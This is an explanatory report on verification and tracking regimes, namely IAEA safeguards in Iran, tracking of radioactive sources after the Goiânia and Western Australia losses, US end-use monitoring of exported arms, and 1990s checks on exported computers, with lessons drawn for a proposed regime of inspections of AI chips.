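The agency wrote in its report of 13 November 2026 that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the agency could not verify the location or condition of the highly enriched uranium, or the location of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. This is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in June that there was a "widespread impression" that the highly enriched uranium was still near an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but inspectors have not confirmed this.

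Iran declared the plant at Isfahan in 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. They still do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

The agency says it has lost "continuity of knowledge" in Iran. It knows the opening stock, but not what has moved since or what remains. To rebuild the account, Iran would have to report where the material is, and inspectors would have to measure it again. If the bombing scattered or buried some of the uranium, inspectors may never be able to explain every gap in the account.

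The agency can report a country to the UN Security Council if it cannot verify that the country is complying, even without proof of a diversion. In September 2026 its board referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting that November (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran replies that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes.

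War can interrupt inspections even when a government cooperates. The agency could not verify some of Ukraine's declared material in 2025 for reasons outside Ukraine's control, but it found no signs of diversion there.

### What the checks cost

In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other on-site checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of more than two per location. An ordinary chemical plant, by contrast, might wait decades for a chemical weapons inspection. In 2023 the agency's inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

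Baker puts the agency's verification budget for 2022 at about $150 million. Dividing this by the number of locations and checks in 2024 gives roughly $115,000 per location and $50,000 per check. These averages are rough because they combine different years and the budget also pays for work away from the sites. The full cost is higher, since operators pay for their own record-keeping and some governments give the agency extra money and equipment.

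### Baker's case for inspecting AI chips

Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, asks whether inspectors could verify a treaty on training large AI models. Under the proposal, each advanced chip would have a built-in mechanism, such as a tamper-evident log of its activity. Inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners had declared and that nobody had interfered with the mechanism.

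Chip owners would worry about spies, as nuclear operators did. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. During missile inspections under a later treaty, soft covers let inspectors count the warheads without seeing their design. Baker thinks similar precautions could work in data centres if engineers first develop secure ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them.

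Baker roughly estimates that inspecting chips in data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. The estimate leaves out the cost of adding the mechanism to the chips and any computing speed lost by using it. It also assumes that the treaty would cover only very large training runs and that developers could not get around it with ordinary consumer chips.

Baker also recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand later. Nuclear safeguards first covered research reactors, then all declared facilities. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991, inspectors also began to look for undeclared facilities. Governments accepted intrusive inspections more easily after some experience with milder ones. The risk is that a weak system may stay weak until something goes badly wrong, as safeguards did until 1991.

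### Objections to the comparison

Baker acknowledges several differences between the nuclear and AI cases. Governments negotiated nuclear controls after seeing what the weapons could do, but some of the dangers of AI are still speculative, so governments may be less willing to pay for AI inspections or tolerate them. Uranium enrichment leaves traces that inspectors can pick up with a cloth, while a secret data centre has no obvious equivalent. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to work out what a piece of software was doing. In one respect chips are easier to control, because fewer firms can make them than can mine or process uranium.

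Baker counts a problem as manageable if at least one nuclear agreement overcame a problem of similar difficulty. That test is also fairly easy to pass, and the precedents come from different agreements. Two superpowers shared the locations of their bases, and a much larger group of countries accepted routine inspections of their power plants. A treaty on AI might have to solve all of these problems at once and among the same countries.

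The war in Iran has also weakened the precedent for declaring locations. When Baker wrote in 2023, it was reassuring that nearly all countries had told inspectors where their nuclear facilities were. Since then, two countries have bombed facilities that Iran had declared. The attackers may well have known the locations anyway, but a government asked to declare its most important data centres could still see the declaration as a list of targets.

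Nuclear accountancy also depends on a measured opening stock, which doesn't exist for chips already sold. Chips have no agreed significant quantity either. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, but better algorithms can reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. If that number fell from 1,000 to 100, inspectors at a site with 10,000 chips would need to check 295 chips instead of 30 to have the same chance of noticing that this many were missing.

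## What happens to tracked items when their owners no longer want them?

Some owners sell an unwanted item or pay for its disposal, but others put it in a storeroom and forget it, or leave it behind when they move. Owners are most tempted to avoid disposal when it costs more than the item is worth, as it can with radioactive sources from hospitals and factories. Nuclear inspectors do not check these sources, so tracking them is mainly up to each country's regulator.

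A sealed source is a small amount of radioactive material in a closed capsule. Hospitals use the radiation to treat cancer, and industrial firms use it to find flaws in welds or measure the density of ore. An orphan source is one outside regulatory control, perhaps because it was lost, abandoned, stolen or never registered.

The IAEA sorts radioactive sources into five categories by how dangerous they are. Category 3 starts at the smallest amount that can cause permanent injury, category 2 at ten times that amount and category 1 at 1,000 times, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022). The descriptions in the table come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, and the counts come from the Canadian regulator, CNSC.

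| Category | Danger to someone who holds the unshielded source or keeps it nearby | Sources in Canada's register, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permanent injury likely within minutes, death possible within an hour | 5,863 |
| 2 | Permanent injury possible within minutes or hours, death possible within hours or days | 89,376 |
| 3 | Permanent injury possible after several hours, death unlikely | 99,448 |
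| 4 and 5 | Permanent injury unlikely | 8,151 |

### The machine left behind in Goiânia

In 1971 Brazil's nuclear regulator, CNEN, allowed a private clinic in Goiânia to import a caesium-137 source for cancer treatment. The licence made a physicist and one of the clinic's doctors responsible for the source and required them to report any significant change. The clinic moved around the end of 1985, taking another radiotherapy machine but leaving the one with the caesium, while ownership of the old clinic's contents was in dispute. Nobody gave CNEN the required notice, according to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988). State health authorities were supposed to inspect clinics, but some were more thorough than others.

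Demolition crews later tore down most of the building and left the treatment rooms derelict. On 13 September 1987 two people looking for scrap metal removed the part of the machine that held the source and damaged the capsule while trying to take it apart. By 18 September they had sold it to a scrap dealer, who noticed that the material glowed blue in the dark. Friends and relatives came to look, and several families took home fragments the size of rice grains.

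People soon fell ill. One of them suspected the capsule and took what was left of it to the city's public health department. On 28 September a doctor recognised the signs of radiation sickness, and a physicist measured high radiation levels the next day.

Four people died and 28 suffered radiation burns. The authorities checked about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated. They evacuated 200 people from 41 houses, demolished seven houses and filled more than 275 lorries with radioactive waste. More than 700 workers took part in the response, according to the IAEA's *Radiation sources*. The IAEA thinks political pressure made the clean-up standards stricter than necessary, which explains much of the waste, but other governments would probably face similar pressure.

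The source was not much safer after almost two years of disuse. Caesium-137 takes about 30 years to lose half its radioactivity, so the source was still at nearly 70 per cent of its 1971 level.

CNEN knew that the clinic had the source, because it had approved the import. But no check in the months between the move and the theft revealed that the clinic had left the source unguarded. CNEN concluded that inspections work only if backed by some form of enforcement, such as making licence holders liable. The IAEA did not know the source's serial number, but inferred from other information that a laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had probably made it around 1970.

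Of the 17 fatal radiation accidents that the IAEA lists for 1945 to 1987, four involved a lost or stolen source.

### A capsule beside the highway

Even an owner who means to look after a radioactive source can lose it. *Lost Radioactive Source Capsule January 2023* (Harris, 2023), a presentation by Rio Tinto's chief adviser on radiological governance, describes one such loss. In December 2022, staff at the company's Gudai-Darri iron ore mine in Western Australia found that a density gauge had come apart, with its caesium capsule still inside the shielding. A contractor reassembled the gauge and packed it for the 1,400-kilometre drive to Perth. On the way, vibration shook the gauge apart, and a loose bolt left a hole in the packaging.

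The package reached Perth around 16 January 2023, but the contractor did not report the capsule missing until the 25th. Until then, the delivery seemed complete because the package had arrived. The tags on sacks of Congolese ore have a similar weakness.

The capsule was 8 millimetres high and 6 millimetres wide. More than 100 people with radiation detectors took part in the search, according to AFAC's *The radioactive capsule*. On 1 February a crew driving at 70 km/h detected the radiation and found the capsule two metres from the edge of the road. Its serial number confirmed that it was the right one, according to Radwaste Solutions' *Cs-137 sealed source found in Western Australia* (2023), but nobody would have got close enough to read the number without the radiation.

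The search was easier because the searchers knew the route and the capsule had fallen on a stretch of road with no communities nearby, according to the Radiological Council's *Information for community members regarding safety of missing radiological capsule* (2023). If a passer-by had taken it home, a search of the highway would have failed.

Harris recommends considering a requirement to measure the radiation outside such a package before departure and on arrival. A lower reading on arrival would suggest that the source is missing. The check would cost little compared with the search, which Rio Tinto offered to pay for. The state regulator brought no charges. The maximum penalty was only A$1,000 plus A$50 for each day the offence continued, according to BusinessLIVE's *Lost radiation capsule to be securely stored in Perth amid investigation* (2023).

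### The American register

The United States tracks individual radioactive sources mainly because it fears a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material. A government working group proposed a tracking system in 2003, and Congress required one in 2005. About 1,300 licence holders began reporting to the National Source Tracking System in January 2009, according to the NRC. The system now covers more than 76,000 sources in categories 1 and 2, held by about 1,400 licence holders.

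A licence sets how much radioactive material a hospital or firm may have, but usually doesn't list the sources it has. The tracking system records each source's make, model, serial number and radioactivity. When licence holders make, ship, receive, dismantle or dispose of a source, they must report it by the end of the next business day. The system does not follow shipments in transit. It also doesn't record most temporary moves to work sites, because the licence holder stays the same.

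Every licence holder must check the register each year against the sources it actually has, as the original rule required (NRC, 2006). Under a similar rule, the Goiânia clinic would have had to account for its caesium at least once between the move and the theft. Neither a missing nor a false report would by itself have secured the source, but a missing one would have given CNEN a reason to visit.

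A radioactive source leaves the active list when its owner exports it, disposes of it or reports it lost or stolen. It also leaves automatically once its radioactivity falls below the category 2 threshold, according to NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the National Source Tracking System*. Iridium-192, which firms use to inspect welds, loses half its radioactivity in 74 days, so an iridium source that starts at twice the threshold leaves the list after that time, when it can still cause permanent injury.

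Reporting takes little time. The NRC (2025) expects 17,825 reports a year, and PolicyRisk's *Government Asks* lists the agency's estimate of the total time, 2,181 hours, or about seven minutes per report. At an assumed $100 an hour, reporting would cost about $218,000 a year, or less than $3 per tracked source. This cost estimate excludes inspections and building and running the database.

### Undercover purchases

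A register of existing owners does not stop a seller from supplying the wrong buyer. GAO has used undercover investigators to test the American controls four times.

| Year | What the investigators attempted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | To bring radioactive material into the country | They succeeded |
| 2007 | To get a licence and buy a dangerous quantity | They got a licence, and sellers agreed to supply them |
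| 2016 | To get licences for three fake companies | They got one licence, and sellers agreed to supply a dangerous quantity |
| 2022 | To order three category 3 sources | Two orders succeeded, and the third failed because someone spotted the fraud |

In 2022 the investigators refused the deliveries, so the material stayed under the control of the sellers and shippers. The tests do not show how often real criminals would succeed, because there were few attempts and GAO was looking for weak points. But the investigators kept succeeding after regulators had tried to fix the problems. GAO says the regulator acted on all three of its 2007 recommendations, though one of the changes did not work properly.

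Since 2013, sellers have been able to check a buyer's licence for category 1 and 2 sources in a central system. After the 2022 test, the regulator reminded licence holders of their duty to verify licences. It was also drafting a rule that would have made sellers of category 3 sources confirm a licence with the authority that issued it, but the commissioners voted not to proceed. By June 2024, nearly all work on the matter had stopped, and 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made since 2012 remained open, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024). A bill introduced in Congress in February 2025 would require both licence checks and central tracking for category 3 sources, but it had made no progress a year later.

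### Whether to track category 3

GAO and the regulator disagree mainly about which harms should count. GAO argues that a dirty bomb with a category 3 source could cause billions of dollars of damage, mostly because people would have to leave the area during the cleanup. It also points out that a buyer could acquire several of these sources. The regulator prioritizes quick deaths and direct injuries from radiation, and told The Washington Times (2024) that existing rules keep sources in every category safe and secure.

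The Goiânia accident supports GAO's point that contamination can do great damage beyond deaths and injuries. But the source there was much stronger than category 3. It had about 51 terabecquerels, while American tracking of caesium-137 starts at 1 terabecquerel. The Australian capsule, at 0.02 terabecquerels, was too weak even for category 3.

Paperwork does not seem to be a strong reason to leave category 3 out. Canada, like the United States, requires reports of every movement only for the top two categories, and adding category 3 there would roughly double the number of tracked sources. If the American reporting time also doubled, it would still be under 4,500 hours a year. The increase could be larger, since many owners of weaker sources may be small firms that have never used the system.

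### What the IAEA's incident figures leave out

Governments reported 147 incidents to the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database in 2024 (IAEA, 2025). Three were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, and 123 were not. There was too little information to classify the other 21. The database covers nuclear material as well as radioactive sources.

Between 1993 and the end of 2025, the IAEA recorded 4,626 unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material (Physics Today, *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material*, 2026), up from 4,243 two years earlier (Nuclear Engineering International, *IAEA reports 4243 nuclear trafficking incidents since 1993*). Subtracting the 147 incidents for 2024 from that increase leaves 236 entries added in 2025. Some of these may be late reports of older incidents, so they do not prove that 2025 had unusually many.

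Of the incidents, 730 were thefts or attempted thefts, and almost 55 per cent of these happened during authorised transport. Over the past decade the share was nearly 70 per cent, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). In more than 59 per cent of the transport cases, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the material has not been recovered, which works out to roughly 240 thefts.

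These figures include only losses that someone noticed and a government chose to report. Only 31 countries reported incidents in 2023. A database like this could not have listed the Goiânia source until September 1987, when it had been unguarded for almost two years. A rise in reports could also mean that owners are checking their stocks more carefully.

### Making disposal cheaper than abandonment

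An American owner may be able to return an unwanted radioactive source to the manufacturer, pass it to another licence holder or send it to a waste site. Some sources have no disposal site yet, so their owners have to store them securely or wait for the Department of Energy to collect them. An owner who is short of money may prefer to do nothing. AI chips are different because an unwanted chip can usually be sold.

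Suppose a clinic would have to pay $20,000 to dispose of an old radioactive source. If it abandons the source, it has a 10 per cent chance of a $50,000 fine, an expected cost of $5,000, so abandoning it is $15,000 cheaper. A fine above $200,000 would make disposal cheaper, but a bankrupt clinic could not pay it.

A deposit avoids this problem because the owner pays it when buying the source. If the clinic has paid $25,000 and gets it back only on proof of disposal, abandoning the source costs an expected $30,000, compared with $20,000 for disposing of it properly. If the clinic goes bankrupt, the regulator can use the deposit to remove the source. But the deposit has to rise with prices. At 3 per cent inflation, a disposal that costs $20,000 today will cost about $48,500 in 30 years. Deposits also make it harder for hospitals with little money to afford equipment.

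European Union law has required financial security or an equivalent arrangement for the most active sources since 2003, including in case the owner goes out of business. France also makes suppliers take back the sealed sources they have sold. The hospital then does not have to find a disposal site, and the supplier can include the cost of take-back in the original price. But take-back works only if the supplier still exists and someone can identify the source, and in Goiânia it was uncertain even who had made the source.

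Radiation detectors at scrapyards and steelworks can catch abandoned sources without a serial number or an honest declaration from the owner. In Goiânia, a detector at the scrap dealer's gate could have raised the alarm by 18 September, three days before someone broke the capsule open. In a similar accident in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, a source went through a scrapyard and ended up in steel bars. The authorities found out in January 1984, when a lorry carrying some of the bars set off a detector at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico.

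Thick shielding can hide a source from a detector, and harmless loads such as ceramics can trigger false alarms. The scrapyard must also know how to respond to a real alarm. If it turns the lorry away, the driver may dump the source by the road. If it keeps the source and has to pay for disposal, it has the same reason not to report it as the clinic that abandoned it.

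## Do inspections of exported weapons find diversion?

Inspections of exported weapons find some missing or wrongly transferred items, but the results can't show how many the inspectors overlook. American officials have also often failed to investigate what inspectors reported. A regulator can send inspectors to any hospital in its own country that holds a radioactive source, but an exported missile belongs to a foreign government, so the exporter can inspect it only if that government agreed in advance.

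Governments that receive American weapons promise to use them only for authorised purposes, to keep them secure and not to pass them on without permission. The Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme monitors weapons that the US government sells or gives to other governments. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks some of the weapons and parts that American companies sell abroad under licence.

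### Counting missiles by serial number

Most items under Golden Sentry get only routine checks. Military staff at an American embassy must check at least one item each quarter, which they do while visiting a base on other business. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes a visit on which officials saw American helicopters undergoing maintenance and recorded no problem. On another occasion, an official noticed markings on American vehicles suggesting that the army had given them to an unauthorised unit.

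Enhanced checks cover items that contain sensitive technology, are easy to divert or would be especially dangerous in the wrong hands. These items include night vision devices, Tomahawk missiles and the Stinger, a portable anti-aircraft missile.

Suppose a country receives 200 Javelin anti-tank missiles. The US Army sends their serial numbers to a central database. Within 90 days, embassy staff visit the depot and check the number on each missile against the database. They count the missiles again every year and inspect the locks and fences. One official told GAO that he always checked the seals on the storage containers and, if a seal was broken, examined the missile for tampering. If a missile is missing, the embassy staff must tell the State Department, which decides whether the country has broken its agreement.

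The staff count every missile instead of a sample, but a missile that disappears the day after a count may go unnoticed for almost a year.

### Checking a commercial buyer

Blue Lantern usually checks companies rather than armies. For example, when an American firm applies for a licence to sell aircraft parts to a foreign dealer, the State Department compares the names on the application with a watch list of about 295,000 people and organisations. If the dealer's name matches, officials may open a check. They ask whether the dealer ordered the parts, who will use them and how the dealer will store them.

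Officials can also check after granting the licence but before shipment, or after delivery, when they try to confirm that the parts arrived. If the answers are unsatisfactory, they close the case as "unfavourable". The department can then refuse the licence, remove the dealer from it, update the watch list or refer the case to its compliance office.

In the 2025 fiscal year, the department opened more than 390 checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, of which 27 per cent were unfavourable. *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives these figures and lists the most common reasons for unfavourable results.

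| Reason for an unfavourable result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Damaging information about a foreign firm, or doubts about its reliability | 27 | 29 |
| Officials could not confirm the order or receipt of the goods | 10 | 20 |
| Officials could not confirm that the foreign firm existed | 1 | 9 |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |

The reasons for 2025 add up to 118, while 27 per cent of 350 cases is about 95, so some cases probably had more than one reason.

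The summary doesn't give the number of licences the department issued, so readers can't calculate what share it checked. If there were 20,000, for example, 390 checks would cover about 2 per cent. The department also reviewed 173,514 matches with its watch list that year. Even if every check had begun with a match, only about one match in 440 would have led to a check. Many of the other matches were probably false alerts, such as those caused by two firms having similar names.

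### Why 27 per cent is not a leakage rate

The State Department deliberately checks licences that look risky, so its results don't show that about a quarter of American arms exports go astray. Suppose that 1,000 of the 20,000 licences look risky, and that there is a problem with 270 of them and with 190 of the other 19,000. If officials check 390 of the risky licences, about 105 results, or 27 per cent, will be unfavourable. But 460 of the 20,000 licences, or 2.3 per cent, have a problem.

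Choosing cases by risk still makes sense, because 390 random checks would find only about nine of the problems. But to estimate the rate of problems across all licences, the department would have to check some at random, or visit every export, as the United States tried to do with powerful computers in the late 1990s.

An unfavourable result does not necessarily mean that goods were diverted. If officials check a company before granting a licence, the exporter has not shipped anything yet. A firm without a secure storeroom may still have all its goods, and one that refuses to cooperate may be hiding something or may just resent the questions. The 20 cases in which officials could not confirm the order or receipt of the goods come closest to diversion, but some of them may concern orders that had not shipped. A favourable result does not rule out diversion either, since a dealer can sell the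 parts after an inspector has seen them.

These problems also make the trend hard to interpret. The share of unfavourable cases was over 40 per cent in the 2019 fiscal year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export End-Use Checks Continue to Find Problems*. It was 30 per cent in 2022 (67 of 226 closed cases), according to WTTL's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* reports that it was more than a third in 2024.

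The fall to 27 per cent in 2025 could mean that buyers had become more reliable, or that the department had included licences that looked less risky, since it opened about a third more checks that year. Refusals to cooperate also rose sharply.

The regional figures are even less stable. In South and Central Asia the share of unfavourable results rose from 16.7 to 50 per cent in a year, but the region accounted for only 4 per cent of the checks opened in 2025, or about 16, so a few cases could explain the whole change.

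### Overdue inventories in Ukraine

Golden Sentry was a peacetime programme, and it struggled when the United States began sending thousands of sensitive weapons to Ukraine in 2022. The embassy in Kyiv closed, and its staff conducted only a limited number of inventories in the first months of the war. By June 2023 Ukraine had received $1.699 billion worth of items that required enhanced checks. Inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion worth of those items, according to the Defense Department inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024).

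An item is overdue if nobody has counted it within 90 days of its entry in the database, or within a year of the last count. The DoD inspector general's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) shows a large improvement.

| Date | Overdue items, as a percentage of all items needing enhanced checks |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | 87 |
| June 2023 | 60 |
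| July 2023 | 56 |
| May 2024 | 12 |

The last figure may be slightly too high, because the follow-up also reports that the total number of items rose by 64 per cent between June 2023 and May 2024 while the number overdue fell by 73 per cent. Those changes would put the overdue share at about 10 per cent.

The main change was that Ukrainian forces began counting the weapons themselves. The Defense Department had changed its rules in December 2022 to allow this in war zones, and Ukraine now reports every quarter. Embassy staff compare the reports with the database and correct the differences. The American armed services also began sending serial numbers before shipment. In a sample of 141 items that came directly from the United States, 137 were in the database within 45 days of transfer.

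The overdue share fell partly because weapons came off the active list after Ukraine reported that it had fired or lost them, so the fall does not mean that inspectors found all the missing weapons. Ukraine later found that it still had 421 items it had listed as lost, destroyed or used.

### Why overdue does not mean diverted

Many of the overdue weapons had probably been fired in combat. About 61 per cent of the items overdue in April 2024 had arrived in 2022 and had never been inventoried. More than half of those were expendable weapons such as Javelin and Stinger missiles. Ukrainian forces had not recorded the serial numbers of the missiles they fired in 2022 and 2023, so the database still listed those missiles as present.

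Allies had also given Ukraine some of their own American weapons with the State Department's permission, but the department did not always tell the officials who kept the database. In a sample of 175 such items, 52 had no inventory on record. Some Stingers listed as in Ukraine may never have left the country that had promised them. The Defense Department agreed to help the State Department write a policy for reporting these transfers.

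The inspector general did not investigate whether anyone had diverted weapons, which was outside the evaluation's scope, but did warn that a high overdue rate "may increase the risk of theft or diversion", as Washington Examiner's *Pentagon's aid to Ukraine poorly tracked and monitored despite improvements* reports. Overdue inventories therefore show where the programme lacks information, but not how many weapons have gone missing. Even an up-to-date inventory is only modest reassurance, especially when the government under inspection did the counting.

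### Too few people to count the weapons

In March 2023 the embassy office responsible for the inventories had one American employee and three local staff at the transit hubs in a neighbouring country. Ukrainian forces had ten barcode scanners, none of them at the front. In a sample of 174 items that entered the database between October 2022 and February 2023, American staff had counted 62, Ukrainian forces had counted 73, and nobody had counted the other 39.

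The office had hoped to conduct inventories inside Ukraine about twice a month. After the inspector general recommended more help at the hubs, the Defense Department agreed to let other American personnel there do initial counts. The agency that runs Golden Sentry disagreed with two other recommendations, one on who should enter scanner data and one on setting dates for repeat inventories.

Staff shortages also affected inspections in Israel. *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025) reports that in November 2024 the Defense Department had records for only 44 per cent of the items there that required enhanced checks, down from 69 per cent before the war in Gaza. Officials could not track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions because Israeli forces were already using much of the equipment. The inspector general blamed staffing and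 wartime conditions. The American military command for the region agreed to an inspection of the embassy office responsible.

The Commerce Department, which also checks exports of AI chips, has had staffing problems in monitoring exported guns. In a separate report on firearms, GAO recommended that Commerce fill staffing gaps and address potentially conflicting duties, and Commerce agreed.

The cost of these checks is hard to establish because GAO's 2025 report gives no budget for Golden Sentry, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg give none for Blue Lantern. If a Blue Lantern check took one official a week, 390 checks would keep about eight people busy for a year. A difficult case abroad could take much longer than a week.

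### Jeeps in Guatemala

An inventory can confirm that a government still has a vehicle, but not how the government uses it. GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022), which examined aid to Guatemala, El Salvador and Honduras, reports that Guatemalan officials allegedly misused Jeeps from the Defense Department several times between 2018 and 2021. The department concluded that in one case they had used the Jeeps to intimidate American embassy staff. Counting the Jeeps would not have revealed this, because the Guatemalan government still had them.

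Defense officials told GAO that Golden Sentry checks only whether a government still has the equipment and keeps it secure. They rely mainly on outside reports to learn of misuse. Neither department had recorded most of the allegations about the Jeeps, so officials could not look for a pattern. The Defense Department had also missed some of the enhanced checks it was supposed to make in the region, because its data did not accurately show which items required them.

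The Defense Department at first rejected two of GAO's five recommendations, arguing that its existing guidance was sufficient. By June 2026 it had carried out one of these two, assigning regional commands to review the data every quarter. It had also written a policy for investigating misuse of equipment that Golden Sentry does not cover. The other three recommendations remained open, including one to evaluate whether the programme gives reasonable assurance about how equipment is used. A chip regime could similarly miss misuse if inspectors confirmed that a chip was in its declared rack but didn't check who was renting it.

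### 158 incidents and three reports to Congress

The Defense Department's tracker listed 158 possible violations in February 2025, mostly from 2019 onwards. GAO found that embassy staff had detected many of them, which is evidence that inspections find problems. But 12 were identified through news reports or social media, 15 through the foreign governments themselves and two through intelligence channels.

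The State Department has to decide which incidents were violations, and GAO found that its records often gave no answer.

| The State Department's entry in the tracker | Closed cases | Open cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clear finding | 32 | none |
| Some information, but no clear finding | 30 | 20 |
| No information on status or finding | 43 | 33 |

Twenty-three of the open cases were more than three years old. In one, a government had allegedly passed an American military vehicle to a terrorist organisation. Five years later, the official responsible for the case could not remember it. In another, an adversary had obtained an anti-tank missile, and the tracker listed its serial number. That case was closed in 2024, but the official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated it.

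Since 2019 the State Department has told Congress about three violations. Two of them, both in the same country, involved a hostile armed group using American vehicles. The third was a failure to keep items secure.

The law requires the department to report substantial violations that may have occurred and any unauthorised transfers that did occur. Many of the 158 incidents may have been too minor to require a report, such as a storeroom with the wrong kind of lock, which could explain some of the gap between 158 and three. But officials could not confirm that they had told Congress about five apparently unauthorised transfers in the tracker, or show that they had considered whether to report most of the other incidents.

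Kathi Lynn Austin, who runs the Conflict Awareness Project, called the number of incidents "extraordinary", according to The Intercept's *The State Department Isn't Telling Congress* (2025). It is hard to say whether 158 is a lot without knowing how many items the inspectors checked. Another critic, John Lindsay-Poland, told The Intercept that most American arms exports are commercial sales, which the count leaves out.

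Some incidents never reach the State Department. Embassy staff in four countries told GAO that they might ask the foreign government to fix a security problem instead of reporting it immediately. That can get a lock replaced quickly, but it also hides repeated failures from the people who approve new sales.

State Department officials said other duties had limited the time they could spend on the problem. The department agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations, though GAO cannot enforce them. They include setting deadlines for investigations, recording the findings and sharing them with embassy staff.

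### Why the exporter may not act

In principle, the United States has strong leverage over a government that breaks its promises. If the president or Congress finds a substantial violation, American law generally bars further sales and deliveries until the president determines that the violation has stopped and receives assurances that it won't happen again. A country that depends on American spare parts and ammunition would have good reason to comply.

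But the exporter usually armed that country to serve its own aims, such as fighting a common enemy, which a ban would undermine. The law therefore lets the president continue some sales and deliveries if stopping them would seriously harm American security, unless Congress objects. Even minor accusations can be awkward, and a defence official told GAO that embassy staff might not report poorly secured night vision devices for fear of disrupting relations with the host country.

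GAO examined 12 incidents in 12 countries. While these were under investigation, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the same countries. The sales may still have been justified, since an allegation may be false or trivial. But the State Department could produce no record of findings or actions for 10 of the incidents, so officials considering a new sale could easily have been unaware of the earlier allegation.

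The department has sometimes used its leverage. After confirming one unauthorised transfer, it paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars planned for it. Threatening to withhold AI chips from a country that lets them be diverted to China could work the same way. The threat would be least credible against a close ally or a very large customer, because carrying it out would also hurt the United States.

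## What happened when the United States had to visit every powerful computer it exported?

Congress told the Commerce Department to visit every powerful computer exported to about 50 countries, whereas the State Department's Blue Lantern programme picks risky cases to check. American officials saw only about a quarter of the computers exported in the first year, mainly because China allowed almost no visits. Ordinary computers soon became as fast as the ones the law covered, and the government kept raising the speed threshold for mandatory visits.

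### Looser rules in 1996

In 1993 an American company needed a licence to export a computer rated above 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). A computer's theoretical speed can differ from its speed on a real task. The government raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994 and to 2,000 for most exports in January 1996, according to Johnson's *Export Controls* (1998), GAO testimony to the Senate.

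The 1996 rules also sorted countries into four tiers by risk, as McLoughlin and Fergusson explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), a report for Congress.

| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | Never |
| 2 | South America, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for all others |
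| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | Always, and the government normally refused |

For a tier 3 sale between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, the exporter had to decide whether the buyer was civilian. This was especially hard in China, where many state-owned companies have close ties to the army. Licence applications fell from 459 in the 1995 fiscal year to 125 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, China bought 77 computers above 2,000 MTOPS, all without an individual licence.

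The government had relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that by 1997 computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be too widely available to control. Johnson objected that the study gave no empirical evidence for this and did not examine what countries such as China could do with the machines. The study's principal author said the government's data were too poor for such an assessment.

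### Computers in Sarov and Changsha

Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences and installed them at Arzamas-16, the site in Sarov where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. The United States had already refused several requests to export computers for Russian nuclear work. It demanded the IBM computers back, but after two years of negotiations it settled for having them moved to a new commercial computing centre, also in Sarov.

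In China, officials found a Sun Microsystems computer at an army weapons research institute in Changsha. One of Sun's Hong Kong distributors had allegedly sold it without a licence in 1997. The computer went back to the United States that November.

Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which became law on 18 November 1997. Exporters had to tell the Commerce Department before they sent any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce had to visit every such computer after delivery, a check known as post-shipment verification.

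### Ten days to object

An American company that wanted to sell a 4,000-MTOPS computer to an Indian university first had to notify the Commerce Department. Under the act, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, Commerce had 24 hours to forward the notice to the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The company could ship if none of the five agencies objected in writing within ten days. If any of them objected, the notice became a licence application, according to the Federal Register (1998).

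Exporters filed 938 notices between February 1998 and March 1999, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). The agencies cleared 828, objected to 101 and returned nine as incomplete. They objected to about 12 per cent of the notices for China, often because they thought a telecommunications company was too close to the army. They objected to 54 per cent of those for India, mainly because of American sanctions after India's nuclear tests in May 1998.

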